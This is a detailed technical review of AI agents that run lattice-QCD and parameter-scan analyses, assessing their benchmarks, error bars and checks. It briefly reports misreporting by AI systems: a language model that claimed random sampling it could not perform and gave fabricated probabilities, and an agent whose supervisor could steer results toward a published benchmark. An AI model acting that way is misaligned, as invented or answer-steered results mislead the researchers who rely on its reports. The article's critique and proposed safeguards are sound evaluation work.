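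Finally, PhysMaster removes the leading effect of finite momentum. Tan, Gong and colleagues write this correction as $A(x)\,(1/P_1^2-1/P_2^2)$, and both analyses fit it for $x$ between 0.3 and 0.7. The experts then extrapolate to zero grid spacing and the physical pion mass.

The kernel is computed from a ratio, so some mistakes cancel. Tan, Miao and colleagues say that PhysMaster chose the correct Wilson loop for each matrix element, but the final kernel would be a poor test of that. For long loops, $Z_E$ falls roughly exponentially with length. If a program read every loop one grid step too long, all the matrix elements at a given $b_\perp$ would be multiplied by nearly the same factor at every momentum, and that factor would cancel. Any error in $Z_O$ would also cancel. A mistake that depended on $z$, such as using $2L+z$ for negative $z$, would not cancel in general.

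### What changed before journal publication

Tan, Miao and colleagues posted their preprint in March 2026, and *Chinese Physics C* received the paper in May. The journal version has the same main equations, but its claims about the agent are much more modest.

| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent works "in a fully autonomous manner" | The agent automates the work after people specify the theory, the renormalisation method and the functional forms |
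| Time | The workflow shrinks "from months to hours" | The analysis takes a few hours once the correlators are ready |
| Extrapolation in grid spacing and pion mass | Among the steps that take a few hours | Still in the abstract, but no longer among the steps that take a few hours |
| Choice of formulas | The search covers "model selection" | The agent optimises within formulas that people supplied |
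| Error control | "statistically and systematically controlled" | "statistically controlled" |
| Large distances | Better signal-to-noise ratio | Better stability, with added model dependence |

The journal version also lists five sources of systematic uncertainty that the analysis does not quantify separately: excited states, renormalisation, the tail, the Fourier transform and the extrapolation to infinite momentum. These cover most of the steps described above.

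The preprint disclosed some human input. It said "we let it use" a particular formula for the dependence on $b_\perp$, and acknowledged that the formula introduced model dependence. But a reader of the abstract would probably have thought that the agent chose the method. The revised text makes clear that the agent's main contribution was to carry out and tune a method that experts had already chosen.

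### Agreement with its own source

The earlier paper by Tan, Gong and colleagues supplied not only the data and part of the agent's library but also the benchmark.

Both analyses use the same data, so they share any fault in the configurations or correlators. They also share much of the method, including the formula for the tail, the type of matching factor and the range of $x$. The experts estimated the uncertainty from the tail by moving the start of the fit while keeping the same formula, so agreement with their result is no evidence that the formula is right. Agreement does test the parts that PhysMaster did itself, such as the code, the plateau fits and the choice of fitting windows. But agreement within errors is a much looser test than the number-by-number comparison that an overlapping group used for LQCDMaster.

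According to Dai and colleagues, the supervisor uses the library when it assigns rewards, and criticism draws partly on the library's numerical results. An attempt that disagreed with the published kernel could therefore have received a low reward and few follow-ups. Tan, Miao and colleagues do not say whether the supervisor compared kernel values this way. They do say that the last stage of PhysMaster's own workflow compares the final kernel with conventional lattice results, so the benchmark was not an outside test.

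Dai and colleagues had run an earlier version of the analysis in December 2025, at a single separation of three grid steps. PhysMaster stores successful methods for reuse, so the later run may also have drawn on that one.

In the December run's more detailed comparisons, the agent's bare matrix elements agreed with the experts' within statistical errors across the full range of $z$, which is evidence that the agent could do the plateau fits. The real parts differed noticeably after the Fourier transform. Dai and colleagues attributed this to different treatments of the tail and noted that the experts' extrapolation had been more conservative. The final kernels still agreed within errors.

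That final agreement is hard to interpret because the December run set the matching factor $H$ to 1, which leaves out the first correction from perturbation theory. A formula in Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues (2025), *Collins-Soper Kernel and Reduced Soft Function in Lattice QCD*, puts this correction at about −0.15 for the momenta in question, at $x=0.5$. If the expert value included the correction, the errors were wide enough to hide its absence from the agent's value. If the expert value also left it out, the comparison could not have revealed the omission.

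In the later paper, the step-by-step comparison is at four grid steps (about 0.42 fm) on one set of configurations with a pion mass of 228 MeV. PhysMaster reproduces the benchmark there within uncertainties. The signal is much weaker near 1 fm, where the agent's result depends on an extra assumption.

### Why the errors got smaller

For the final kernel, PhysMaster does not treat each transverse distance separately. It fits all of them together with a formula that the researchers supplied. The real part is

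$$\mathrm{Re}\,\tilde f=N\,x^\alpha(1-x)^\alpha\,e^{-g_1b_\perp-g_2b_\perp^2}\left(a_0+a_1b_\perp+a_2b_\perp^2\right)$$

and the imaginary part has the same form with coefficients $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Below 0.3 fm, perturbation theory also constrains the fit. The precise data at short distances then help to determine the curve at long distances, where the data are poor. The journal version gives this as the reason for the smaller errors and warns that the formula adds model dependence.

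For example, suppose the analyst assumes that $K$ is proportional to distance, and a measurement at 0.2 fm gives −0.20 ± 0.02. The formula then predicts −1.0 ± 0.1 at 1 fm. A direct measurement there might have an error of 0.5, so the formula seems to have made the result five times more precise. But if the true curve flattens and $K$ is really −0.5 at 1 fm, the prediction is wrong by five times its stated error. If the direct measurement gives −0.5 ± 0.5, the pull between it and the prediction is only about 1, so an analyst would call them consistent.

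The same thing can happen with real data. As an illustration, Tan, Gong and colleagues fitted several one-parameter formulas to a combination of lattice results for the kernel, ignoring correlations. Two of the formulas describe the long-distance part as

$$-2g\,b_\perp b_* \qquad\text{and}\qquad -2g\ln(b_\perp/b_*)$$

where $b_*$ is close to $b_\perp$ at short distances and levels off at long ones. Both fit the lattice results well, with $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom of 0.80 and 0.97. With the fitted values of $g$, the formulas give −0.37 and −0.38 at 0.5 fm. At 1 fm they give −0.79 ± 0.04 and −0.64 ± 0.03. The gap between them is about four times either error, and neither error includes any allowance for the choice of formula.

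Tan, Gong and colleagues described this effect, writing that fits to experimental data usually get smaller errors than lattice calculations by imposing a formula for the dependence on $b_\perp$. They presented it as an advantage that their own calculation did not impose one. The PhysMaster analysis did, and so lost that advantage. The two sets of error bars also cover different sources of error, since the experts estimated separate systematic errors for the tail and the infinite-momentum limit.

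But the global fit cannot fully explain PhysMaster's small errors. They were already noticeably smaller than the experts' in the December run, which treated a single distance. Dai and colleagues suggested that this "may be due to the neglect of systematic uncertainties" from the extrapolation. If so, at least some of the apparent gain in precision came from leaving those uncertainties out of the error bar.

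### What a referee should ask

A referee should first ask which coefficients in the global formula PhysMaster fits separately at each momentum. The left-hand side of the formula depends on $P^z$, but nothing on the right-hand side is marked as depending on it. If all the coefficients were the same at every momentum, $\tilde f$ would be too, so its ratio between any two momenta would be 1 and $K$ would contain only the matching factor. So at least some of the coefficients must vary with momentum.

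Which ones vary can determine how the kernel behaves at long distances. Leaving out the matching factor, and at a fixed $x$, the formula gives

$$K(b_\perp)=\frac{1}{\ln(P_1/P_2)}\left[\text{const}-\Delta g_1\,b_\perp-\Delta g_2\,b_\perp^2+\ln\frac{q_1(b_\perp)}{q_2(b_\perp)}\right]$$

where $\Delta g_1$ and $\Delta g_2$ are the differences between the coefficients at the two momenta. The functions $q_1$ and $q_2$ combine the real and imaginary polynomials, and their ratio normally approaches a constant at large distances. If $g_2$ varies with momentum, the kernel eventually grows as the square of the distance. If only $g_1$ varies, it grows linearly. If neither varies, it levels off. The polynomials may still matter at 1 fm, but the choice could easily affect the answer there. Vladimirov's calculation, based on a theory of pions and nucleons at low energies, favours a nearly constant kernel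 at large distances.

The referee should also ask for results from other formulas, including some that level off and some that keep changing. If all the formulas fit the data about equally well, the error bar should include the spread between their results. Tan, Miao and colleagues plan to try such variations in future work. They say a run takes a few hours, so ten alternatives would take a few days at most.

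A closure test would check the error bars directly. Someone would choose a kernel, generate artificial correlators from it with realistic noise, and give them to PhysMaster. With 100 such data sets, the true value at 1 fm should lie within the stated one-standard-deviation error about 68 times. The artificial data should come from several kernels, most of which do not follow the formula that the agent fits.

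Finally, PhysMaster should repeat the analysis without the benchmark in its library. This seems feasible, because Dai and colleagues have already run it without literature access on another problem, the first excitation energy of lithium. It got 0.0675 hartree, compared with a measured 0.0679. (That agreement flatters the calculation somewhat. Both of the energy levels that it subtracted were about 0.06 hartree too high, and the errors nearly cancelled.)

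A hidden shift in the data would also guard against the model relying on its memory of the published paper. A colleague could multiply every nonlocal correlator at momentum $P$ by $(P/P_0)^s$, where $P_0$ is any fixed momentum. In the formula for $K$, this adds $s\ln(P_1/P_2)$ to the logarithm, and dividing by $\ln(P_1/P_2)$ then shifts $K$ by exactly $s$. With $s=0.3$, an analysis based on the data should return a kernel 0.3 higher. The shift would have to fade out at short distances, where perturbation theory fixes the kernel's value.

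### The authors' case

Dai and colleagues wrote that their main aim was to speed up and standardise lattice analysis, and that the kernel was only a demonstration. It is reasonable to test an automated workflow on a problem with a known answer. They estimate that PhysMaster did the labour-intensive parts of this kind of project in under six hours, compared with one to three months for a senior PhD student. Even if an expert then had to check the result, that could save a lot of work.

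Imposing a formula is also normal practice in fits to experimental data, and according to Tan, Gong and colleagues, an earlier lattice calculation needed an explicit formula for the dependence on $b_\perp$ to extrapolate to zero grid spacing. The kernel should vary smoothly with distance, and short-distance data contain some information about its behaviour farther out. A fit that uses this information can be better than one that treats every distance separately, provided the error bar includes the uncertainty in the formula.

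Other lattice calculations give some support to the expert benchmark, and so indirectly to PhysMaster's result. *Determination of the Collins-Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD* (Schlemmer, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2021) studied nucleons instead of pions and used averages over $x$, which avoids the assumed tail. The resulting kernel agreed well with experimental extractions and earlier lattice studies, although the calculation used one set of configurations with a heavy pion of 422 MeV. Andreas Schäfer worked on both this calculation and the expert one that PhysMaster reanalysed.

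*Transverse-momentum-dependent pion structures from lattice QCD* (2025) used a gauge-fixed method without the staple-shaped path, which removes a major source of noise and the need for Wilson-loop renormalisation. Its kernel agreed with perturbation theory at short distances and with other recent lattice results at longer ones. *Collins-Soper kernel from lattice QCD at the physical pion mass* (2023) simulated pions at their physical mass but used only one grid spacing, so its comparison with fits to experimental data was preliminary.

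These calculations use different configurations and, in some cases, quite different methods, so a coding error or a bad data set is unlikely to have affected them all in the same way. Tan, Gong and colleagues found that their own kernel was compatible with several other lattice results and more precise than them. But those other results provide no independent test of PhysMaster's smaller error bars near 1 fm. They are less precise there than the expert benchmark, so they could agree with PhysMaster's curve even if it were wrong by several of its own error bars.

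## LQCDMaster: 70 lattice programs compared with expert code

PhysMaster started from correlators that experts had already computed. An overlapping group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built LQCDMaster for the earlier step, writing the programs that measure correlators. This step can be tested much more strictly, because two correct programs for the same measurement should give the same numbers.

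A user describes the measurement in words, for example the two-point function of a pion that starts at a given grid point. A two-point function is the basic correlator described earlier. A three-point function adds a current, an operator that probes the particle as it travels. The agent plans the calculation, writes a program, tests it and prepares the job for a computing cluster. The programs use PyQUDA, a library that lets physicists run the whole calculation from Python, as *Use QUDA for lattice QCD calculation with Python* (2024) describes.

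Gao and colleagues say that an expert typically needs hours or days and three to five rounds of debugging per measurement. Many bugs crash the program or give obvious nonsense. A wrong index, flavour or sign is more dangerous because the program can run normally and give a smooth curve for the wrong quantity.

### A sign error in the proton

To compute a correlator, the program must pair each quark created at the start with a quark of the same flavour removed at the end. Each complete set of pairs is a Wick contraction. For each contraction, the program multiplies the quarks' propagators, which describe how a quark travels through a given field configuration, and sums over colour and spin. Swapping two identical quarks changes the sign of the contraction's contribution.

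A charged pion has only one contraction, and Briceño writes it with a minus sign. A program that drops the minus sign flips the sign of every point on the curve, but the mass doesn't change because it comes from the ratio of successive points.

A proton has two up quarks and a down quark. The usual operator pairs one up quark with the down quark and leaves the other up quark unpaired. The up quarks keep these roles in the direct contraction, $D$, and swap them in the exchange contraction, $X$. Shrimal and Padmanath (2026), in *ConCorD*, a program that generates contractions automatically, give $D$ a sign of +1 and $X$ a sign of −1, so the correlator is $D-X$.

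Suppose a program computes $D+X$ instead. This can be rewritten as

$$D+X=\tfrac13\,(D-X)+\tfrac23\,(D+2X)$$

The first bracket is the correct proton correlator. If all the quarks have the same mass, the second is the correlator of another baryon, a "flavour singlet" made of three different flavours. So the wrong program computes a mixture of two valid correlators, and the shape of the result may look normal. *Excited Baryons in Lattice QCD* uses the proton formula with this relative sign reversed as a correct part of the correlator of a Λ baryon.

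The lightest singlet with the proton's parity is heavier than the proton, so its part of the mixture decays faster. If the proton's mass is 0.5 per time step, the singlet's is 1.0, and both brackets start at the same size, the mass estimated from neighbouring points falls from 0.80 at step 0 to 0.56 at step 5, 0.505 at step 10 and 0.500 at step 15. This fall looks like ordinary contamination from excited states, and the analyst gets the right mass. But at late times the correlator is only a third of its correct size. If the analyst divides a correct three-point function by it, the resulting matrix element is three times its correct value.

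### The results for two models

The main test, from July 2026, had 70 tasks in five classes. Some of the two-point functions were "nonlocal", meaning that a path of gluon links joins two separated quark fields, as in calculations of parton distributions. As before, a match means agreement with the expert's program to about $10^{-12}$. The agent used GPT-5.4. The group then repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, changing nothing else in the system.

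| Class | Tasks | GPT-5.4: match / sign mismatch / failure | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: match / sign mismatch / failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local two-point | 20 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 1 / 3 |
| Nonlocal two-point | 10 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 2 |
| Wilson loop | 12 | 12 / 0 / 0 | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| Meson three-point | 13 | 13 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 5 |
| Baryon three-point | 15 | 10 / 1 / 4 | 13 / 1 / 1 |
| Total | 70 | 63 / 3 / 4 | 56 / 3 / 11 |

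With GPT-5.4, all 70 programs ran, but four were wrong. All four computed baryon three-point functions and had passed the agent's static checks and a test run. Someone who relied on those checks would have had a wrong program in 4 of 15 baryon tasks, or 27%. The checks caught six routine problems, such as mismatched array shapes and inconsistent output formats, but missed the seven discrepancies that the comparison with expert code revealed.

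In the three sign mismatches, reversing the sign of the entire output made it agree with the expert's. Gao and colleagues count these as differences of convention, which is fair if the user knows which convention the program follows. But the sign matters when someone combines two results. In the decay of a polarised neutron, the ratio of the axial to the vector coupling is about −1.27 in the usual convention, and the formula for the electrons' asymmetry gives about −0.12. If one coupling has the wrong sign, the formula gives −0.99.

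The four failures involved the vector current in the proton, the vector and axial currents in the Λ, and the vector current in the decay of a Λ<sub>b</sub> to a Λ<sub>c</sub>. The vector currents in the proton and the Λ can be checked without expert code, because the time component of the current counts quarks when the current transfers no momentum. The proton has two up quarks and one down quark, so the up result should be twice the down result, apart from noise and small grid effects. The Λ should give equal counts for its three flavours. An agent could run this check itself, but the check would miss an error that appears only when the current transfers momentum.

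Comparing the two models' programs number by number would have been another easy check. GPT-5.4 failed four baryon three-point tasks and DeepSeek failed only one, so DeepSeek must have got at least three of those four right, apart perhaps from an overall sign. The comparison would have exposed at least those three failures, as well as DeepSeek's five failures on meson three-point functions, where GPT-5.4 got everything right. An expert would then know which tasks to examine, though not which program was wrong.

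The scores for single classes are uncertain. Even a class with 13 successes out of 13 could have a true failure rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. Both models are less capable than the best ones now available, which may do better.

Gao and colleagues conclude that new kinds of measurement still need reference comparisons and human review. That limits the time saved. LQCDMaster took about 11 minutes on a baryon three-point function, compared with eight hours for an expert. But if an expert has to write a reference program first, LQCDMaster saves no time until someone can reuse that reference.

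### What the contraction tool fixes

In LQCDMaster, deterministic code works out the contractions instead of the language model. The model calls a tool named `generate_einsum` and describes the quantity to compute in physics terms, such as a baryon two-point function with given quarks. The tool lists the valid quark pairings, assigns the signs, labels the colour and spin indices, and returns the formula for the model to insert in its program. If the tool is correct, the sign error in the proton example cannot happen.

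Tools like this are older than AI agents. *Quark Contraction Tool* (2016) describes a program that generates contractions automatically, and recommends using it to check handwritten code.

The tool computes whatever the model specifies, so more of the remaining errors are in the specification. DeepSeek's failures on meson three-point functions came mainly from wrong flavour assignments in the task parameters. For example, a positive kaon contains an up quark and a strange antiquark. If the user wants the current on the strange antiquark and the model enters "up", the tool returns a correct formula for the wrong quantity. Counting quarks might not reveal the error, because the kaon contains one of each and the two results differ only in sign at zero momentum transfer. At larger momentum transfers they also differ in size, but both still look reasonable.

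A person can catch such a mistake without reading any code. LQCDMaster pauses after planning so that a physicist can review the hadrons, propagators and measurements. Gao and colleagues do not say whether anyone corrected plans this way during the benchmark.

The cause of GPT-5.4's baryon failures is harder to identify. For three-point functions, the tool supplies only the formula for a block that combines the final hadron with the quarks that the current does not touch. The program must then use that block as the source for a second propagator calculation and attach the current. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to the routing of spin and colour and to conventions for particular transitions. DeepSeek used the same tool and got at least three of those four tasks correct up to a sign, so the fault in those three was probably in how GPT-5.4 called the tool or in the surrounding code.

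### The Claude Code baseline

To test whether their lattice tools and instructions mattered, Gao and colleagues gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with only the PyQUDA documentation. It produced no working program for any of the 20 local two-point functions, the easiest class. They conclude that documentation alone is not enough.

This is weak evidence about how much the tools improve the physics. A program that doesn't run is an obvious failure, so the result doesn't show how often a general agent writes code that runs but gives wrong answers. Zero out of 20 on the easiest tasks could also reflect a problem with the installation or the library's interface. The paper does not name the Claude model, or say how many attempts it had or whether it could run and debug its code. The comparison removed the contraction tool and the written instructions together, so it cannot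 separate their effects.

Other benchmarks have made fairer comparisons. *El Agente Quntur* (2026), on quantum chemistry, named Claude Opus 4.5 as its baseline model, ran it five times on each of 17 questions, and graded it with the same rubrics as its own agent. *HEPTABench* (2026) gave several coding agents the same particle-physics task with different sets of specialist tools. The tools made every agent's results more accurate and less variable, which supports Gao and colleagues' general claim.

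A practical baseline would also include the help a lattice group normally provides. Grid's *CLAUDE.md* (2026), Claude Code's instruction file for another lattice library, covers build settings, tests and common mistakes, and points to separate notes on known problems, including graphics processors that silently return wrong answers. A general agent with that kind of guidance and a contraction tool might do much better than the one tested.

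### A diagonal path with no published answer

The benchmark covers measurements that experts already knew how to program. Gao and colleagues also tried one that, to their knowledge, nobody had done. It was a new way to calculate a meson's light-cone distribution amplitude, which describes how the meson's momentum divides between its quark and antiquark. The standard lattice calculation joins the two with a straight path of gluon links along one axis of the grid, and the new version used a diagonal path. Physicists supplied the idea, and LQCDMaster wrote the program within minutes.

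This is the result mentioned earlier that agreed with an independently written program only "within statistical uncertainties", although both programs used the same configurations.

Once the configuration and the source (the place and form in which the quarks start) are fixed, a calculation of this kind usually involves no further randomness. The propagator is the solution of a set of linear equations, and the contraction is arithmetic. If a correct program gives 0.41 on the first configuration and 0.47 on the second, any other correct program should give the same two values, apart from differences of perhaps one part in $10^{10}$ due to rounding and the precision at which the equation solver stops. If the statistical error is 2%, requiring agreement only to within that error is about two hundred million times looser than necessary.

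Tiny disagreements can be informative too. When Shrimal and Padmanath compared ConCorD with independent code, most results agreed to about $10^{-14}$, but those for a local meson at rest differed by about $3\times10^{-9}$, which is too small to see in a plot. They traced the difference to an assumption in ConCorD that certain stored vectors were exactly perpendicular and of unit length. When ConCorD used the actual vectors, the difference fell to $6\times10^{-15}$.

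The looser agreement in the diagonal test may come from different choices in the two programs rather than an error. They may have used different sources. A diagonal path on a grid also has to be a staircase, so one program may have stepped in $x$ first and the other in $y$ first. These differences would change the values on each configuration, even if the averages should agree. The group could test this explanation by making both programs use the same choices and repeating the comparison on a single configuration, which would take little computing time.

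Some errors would also be invisible in the published plot. It shows only the real part of a "reduced" matrix element, which normally means a ratio in which constant factors cancel, so a wrong constant factor would probably not show. Following the path backwards or reversing the momentum would probably not show either, because these mistakes typically change only the sign of the imaginary part.

Some checks do not need a second program. When the path has zero length, the answer must equal the ordinary local two-point function, for which all 20 GPT-5.4 programs had matched expert code. Another check uses a symmetry of QCD. Rotating the colours differently at every grid point, and changing the links to match, must leave the correlator unchanged to within rounding error. This check would usually catch a missing or misplaced link, but not a wrong flavour, which leaves the symmetry intact.

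### What checked the nuclear masses?

LQCDMaster also produced masses for the proton, the deuteron, the triton (a proton and two neutrons), the Λ baryon and two nuclei that contain a Λ. The number of contractions is the product of the factorials of the quark counts for each flavour, so a triton, with four up quarks and five down quarks, has $4!\times5!=2880$ contractions. Writing them all by hand would be tedious and error-prone.

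Gao and colleagues report no reference program for these masses. None of the 70 tasks involved a system of several hadrons, so the benchmark did not test the contraction tool's separate routine for such systems. Gao and colleagues list large multi-particle operators among the cases that still need systematic testing. *AI scientist for LQCD* (Gao, 2026), a set of slides for a July 2026 talk, presents these multi-hadron contractions as something LQCDMaster can automate. Gao also notes there that at least two people need to check an analysis of lattice data.

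Such checks are possible even at this size. Shrimal and Padmanath compared ConCorD's triton correlator, with all 2880 terms, against independent code and found agreement to $10^{-14}$. They also used exact identities. For example, if the up and down quarks have the same mass, a certain combination of a proton and a neutron must have the same correlator as two protons. The first calculation has 144 terms and the second has 48, but the results agreed to about $10^{-16}$ on both configurations they tried. LQCDMaster's developers could check the same identity without any trusted code.

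Even correct contractions would not guarantee correct energies. For years, several groups reported that two nucleons form a bound state in simulations with heavy pions. *Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass* (Bulava, Clark and colleagues, 2025) ruled out such a state at a pion mass of 714 MeV and concluded that earlier work had misidentified the energy levels. *Interaction between two hadrons in lattice QCD* (2025) calls this the consensus and says similar claims for three or more baryons are "very likely to be false".

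Many of the earlier calculations created the pair with one operator and removed it with a different one. The squared weights $|A_n|^2$ in the correlator then become products of two different numbers, and these products can be negative. Suppose the next energy level is 38 MeV above the lowest and has a weight of −0.5 relative to it. On a grid with LQCDMaster's spacing, the estimated energy would be about 26 MeV too low at step 10 and 22 MeV too low at step 15. With noisy data, an analyst could easily mistake this slow change for a plateau and report a bound state that doesn't exist. Comparing two programs with identical contractions would not reveal the error, because their results would match to twelve digits.

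LQCDMaster's deuteron result can now be compared with an outside calculation. *Two-nucleon systems at $m_{\pi}\approx292$ MeV from lattice QCD* (2026) studies pairs of nucleons at almost the same pion mass as LQCDMaster's benchmark, about 290 MeV. The comparison would have to use the difference between the deuteron's energy and that of two separate nucleons, which in nature is only 2.2 MeV out of a total of 1,876 MeV. A plot of total masses can therefore look right even if the calculation is wrong about whether the deuteron is bound.

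## LaMET-Agent and EasyScan: leaving the numerical work to fixed code

LQCDMaster uses deterministic code for one part of the calculation, the quark contractions, and its language model writes the rest of the program. LaMET-Agent, released in September 2026, uses fixed routines for all the arithmetic, and its model chooses among options that the developers allow.

Language models can make up numerical results, which is a good reason to keep them away from the arithmetic. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to estimate the probability of several candidate proteins without any tools. Its reasoning described drawing random samples, which it had no way of doing, and it then reported made-up results. It gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%.

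### The manifest and its contract

A LaMET-Agent analysis starts with a manifest, a file that lists the input data, the quantity to compute, the analysis steps and the settings for each step. The user can revise the manifest in conversation with a language model. In one example from He and colleagues, the user asks for a different way to extract matrix elements. The model proposes new settings, prompts the user to confirm two of them, and saves the file only after the user accepts it.

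Before anything runs, the code checks the manifest against a set of rules called a contract. For example, a least-squares fit needs time windows, and the switching distance of a hybrid scheme must be one of the grid distances. Each rule has a physical explanation, which the code includes in the error message and passes to the model to help it ask the user the right question.

The contract is especially useful at the matching step, where the kernel must correspond to the renormalisation scheme. Every intermediate file carries labels for the hadron, operator, momentum and renormalisation scheme. The code, rather than the user, selects the kernel from those labels and the requested order of perturbation theory. This should prevent a mismatch if the labels are correct.

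The intermediate files also contain all the resampled values, so another group can restart the analysis from any step. A single random seed in the manifest makes the run repeatable on the same data and software, except for settings the model chose during the run, which may differ next time. To reproduce the result, the user has to copy those recorded choices into the manifest.

### What the language model decides

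During the run, the model answers only narrow requests. If the user has not said where to fit the long-distance tail, the code sends the model a numerical summary of the data, and the model proposes candidate windows, which must start at 0.5 fm or beyond. The code checks the windows, fits the data in each one and calculates $Q$, the chance that a correct formula would fit the data this badly or worse. A fit passes if $Q$ is at least 0.05. If none passes after several rounds, the code publishes the best fit with a warning.

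At the end, a model writes a review of the results and compares them with the literature, but it cannot change the manifest or any number. This removes a risk in PhysMaster, whose supervisor could steer the search towards a published value.

LaMET-Agent can also estimate systematic uncertainties. The user lists variations, such as starting the tail fit one grid step later, and the code repeats all the later steps for each one. If a source of error has only one alternative, the estimated error is the difference between that alternative's result and the central result. If it has several, the estimated error is the difference between the highest and lowest alternative results. As He and colleagues describe it, this range leaves out the central result, so the estimated error could be far too small. If the central result is 1.00 and two alternatives give 1.10 and 1.12, the estimated error is 0.02,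 although both alternatives differ from the central result by at least 0.10.

The automatic variations cover the Fourier transform, matching and extrapolation, but not the correlator fits or renormalisation. Yet correlator fits are among the steps that need the most judgement. The code chooses a fit window from the averaged data and uses it for every resample. The error bar therefore leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of window, unless the user turns on model averaging or sets up extra runs by hand.

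### Four reproductions on published data

He and colleagues tested LaMET-Agent by repeating four published analyses, using the correlators from the original papers. Two analyses calculated the pion's parton distribution, one with a gauge-invariant method and one in Coulomb gauge. The gauge-invariant method joins the two quark fields with a path of gluon links, while the Coulomb-gauge method instead imposes a condition on the gluon field and has less noise at long distances. The other two analyses calculated the distribution amplitudes of the pion and the kaon.

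| Quantity | Lattice spacings | Hadron momenta | Correlator fits | Comparison with the published curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pion distribution, Coulomb gauge | 1 | 2.15 GeV | All passed | Consistent |
| Pion distribution, gauge-invariant | 1 | 1.72 GeV | All passed | Consistent, with visible differences |
| Pion amplitude | 3 | 3 values, about 1.3 to 2.2 GeV | 9 of 9 passed | Error bands overlap over most of the range |
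| Kaon amplitude | 3 | 3 values, about 1.3 to 2.2 GeV | 1 of 9 passed | Consistent within systematic errors |

The paper compares the curves in plots but does not give a pull. It attributes the remaining differences in the pion distributions mainly to the ground-state fits, which LaMET-Agent does not vary automatically.

The researchers had fixed most of the important choices, including the renormalisation scheme, the order of the matching kernel, the terms in the extrapolation and the variations to try. For the gauge-invariant pion distribution, they supplied a single range for the tail fit. Eight of the nine kaon fits had only one candidate window. The reproductions therefore provide little evidence about the model's judgement. The researchers claim only that the reproductions validate "the execution of expert-specified workflows".

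The pion amplitude is the best evidence of the four. LaMET-Agent's curve agrees with the published one even though LaMET-Agent extrapolated to zero grid spacing after the Fourier transform and the published analysis did so before it. The paper also notes that the result has the expected symmetry between quark and antiquark, but this is weaker evidence because the code had already imposed the symmetry before the Fourier transform by discarding the part of the data that would break it.

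### When most of the fits fail

In the kaon run, eight of the nine fits failed the test, too many to be bad luck, which shows the risk of publishing the best available fit. The rule itself is reasonable. Even if all nine fits used correct formulas and were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one failure, and stopping the whole analysis each time would be wasteful.

Some of the failures were severe. A good fit has a $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom of about 1, and the worst kaon fit had 65.3, so the data typically missed the curve by about eight error bars. The paper's text gives a median of 3.54 for the eight failures, but the values in its table have a median of about 7.3. The two medians may come from different runs, which should be possible to check in the stored files.

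The poor fits affected the later steps too. In the final extrapolation, $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom was above 5 at two of the three points the paper quotes. The final error bar accounts for variations in the tail fit, the matching scale and the extrapolation, but not for the failed correlator fits. The central curve may still be roughly right, since a formula that is only slightly wrong can fit very precise data badly. But agreement with the published curve is weak evidence that the analysis is sound, because an analysis with eight failed fits can produce it.

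The automatic consistency check did not help. It reported nine errors in the kaon run, all because the code had applied the pion's renormalisation factor to the kaon. This was intentional and correct, because the factor depends on the operator, not the hadron. The check covers things like units, momenta and schemes, but not the quality of the correlator fits, which the code records separately as warnings. A reader who looked only at the errors would have investigated the renormalisation factor and missed the problem with the fits.

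### Errors that fixed code cannot prevent

If a formula in the fixed code is wrong, every user gets the same wrong result, and rerunning with the same random seed reproduces it exactly. He and colleagues acknowledge developing the code with "substantial assistance" from three AI coding tools, so this code needs expert checking too. But experts can check each version once, instead of checking new code after every run.

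Comparison with published results is only a partial test. For the gauge-invariant pion distribution, LaMET-Agent used the same type of matching kernel as the published analysis, so a mistake in the underlying formula could affect both. Counting the valence quarks before and after matching is a check that needs no reference result, because matching in this scheme should conserve their number. It would catch some mistakes, but not a wrong coefficient in a term that conserves the number whatever its coefficient.

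A manifest can also pass the contract and still be physically wrong. In the hybrid scheme, the code multiplies the long-distance data by

$$e^{(\delta m+m_0)(|z|-z_s)}$$

where $\delta m$ and $m_0$ are numbers that the user supplies. The contract accepts any finite values. The gauge-invariant pion run used $\delta m=0.5207$ GeV. If someone entered a value 10% too high, the data at 1.26 fm would be about 33% too large. The next step fits an exponential tail, which could absorb the mistake by decaying more slowly, so the fit might still pass.

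The shape of the tail is another built-in assumption. LaMET-Agent offers two versions of the asymptotic formula favoured by one side of the dispute described earlier, and its automatic variations change the fit window but keep to that family of formulas. The tail fits for the two pion distributions had a $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom of 0.003 and 0.051. Values so far below 1 usually mean that the points are strongly correlated or that the formula is very flexible. In either case, passing the quality test is poor evidence that the formula is right.

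He and colleagues still want to repeat runs, try models from other companies, compare the agent with human experts, test a wider range of formulas, and check whether the error bars are large enough. They also want to study which choices people can safely delegate. Until these tests are done, it is unclear how much the answer depends on the model's choices.

### Parameter scans with EasyScan

The same division of labour is possible in the search for new particles. Theories of new physics usually have unknown parameters, such as the mass of a dark-matter particle. A parameter scan tries many values, runs physics programs to predict the consequences of each, and compares these predictions with data. *EasyScan_HEP 2* (Xiao, Yue and Zhang, 2026) adapts an existing scanning program for use by agents.

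The user describes the scan in words, and the agent writes a short configuration file with the parameters, their ranges, the programs to run and the data to compare with. If something is missing, such as the location of a program, the agent is instructed to ask instead of guessing. A checker then looks for problems such as wrong paths, invalid ranges and undefined variables before fixed code runs the scan. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the checker cannot verify whether the physics is right.

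They tested this design on 11 tasks, running each three times in each of three conditions with GPT-5.6 Terra. With EasyScan, the agent completed all 33 runs both with and without the special instructions. When the model wrote its own scanning code, it completed 31 of 33, so the difference could easily be chance. The fixed code made the work easier to check, reducing the median amount a person had to review from 124 lines to about 25. Failed program launches also fell from 27 to 7 or 8.

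A silent error would be easy to make in one of the examples. The example involves a new particle that interacts with the Higgs boson, and it uses one program to calculate the amount of dark matter and another to study a phase transition in the early universe. The two programs' definitions of the coupling differ by a factor of two, so the configuration file has to double the value for the second program.

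The example scans couplings up to 0.40. Without the doubling, the second program would test true couplings only up to 0.20. If a strong phase transition required a coupling above 0.25, the scan would find none, even though both programs would run normally. The benchmark does not show whether an agent would notice the mismatch, because the tasks specify the factor of two.

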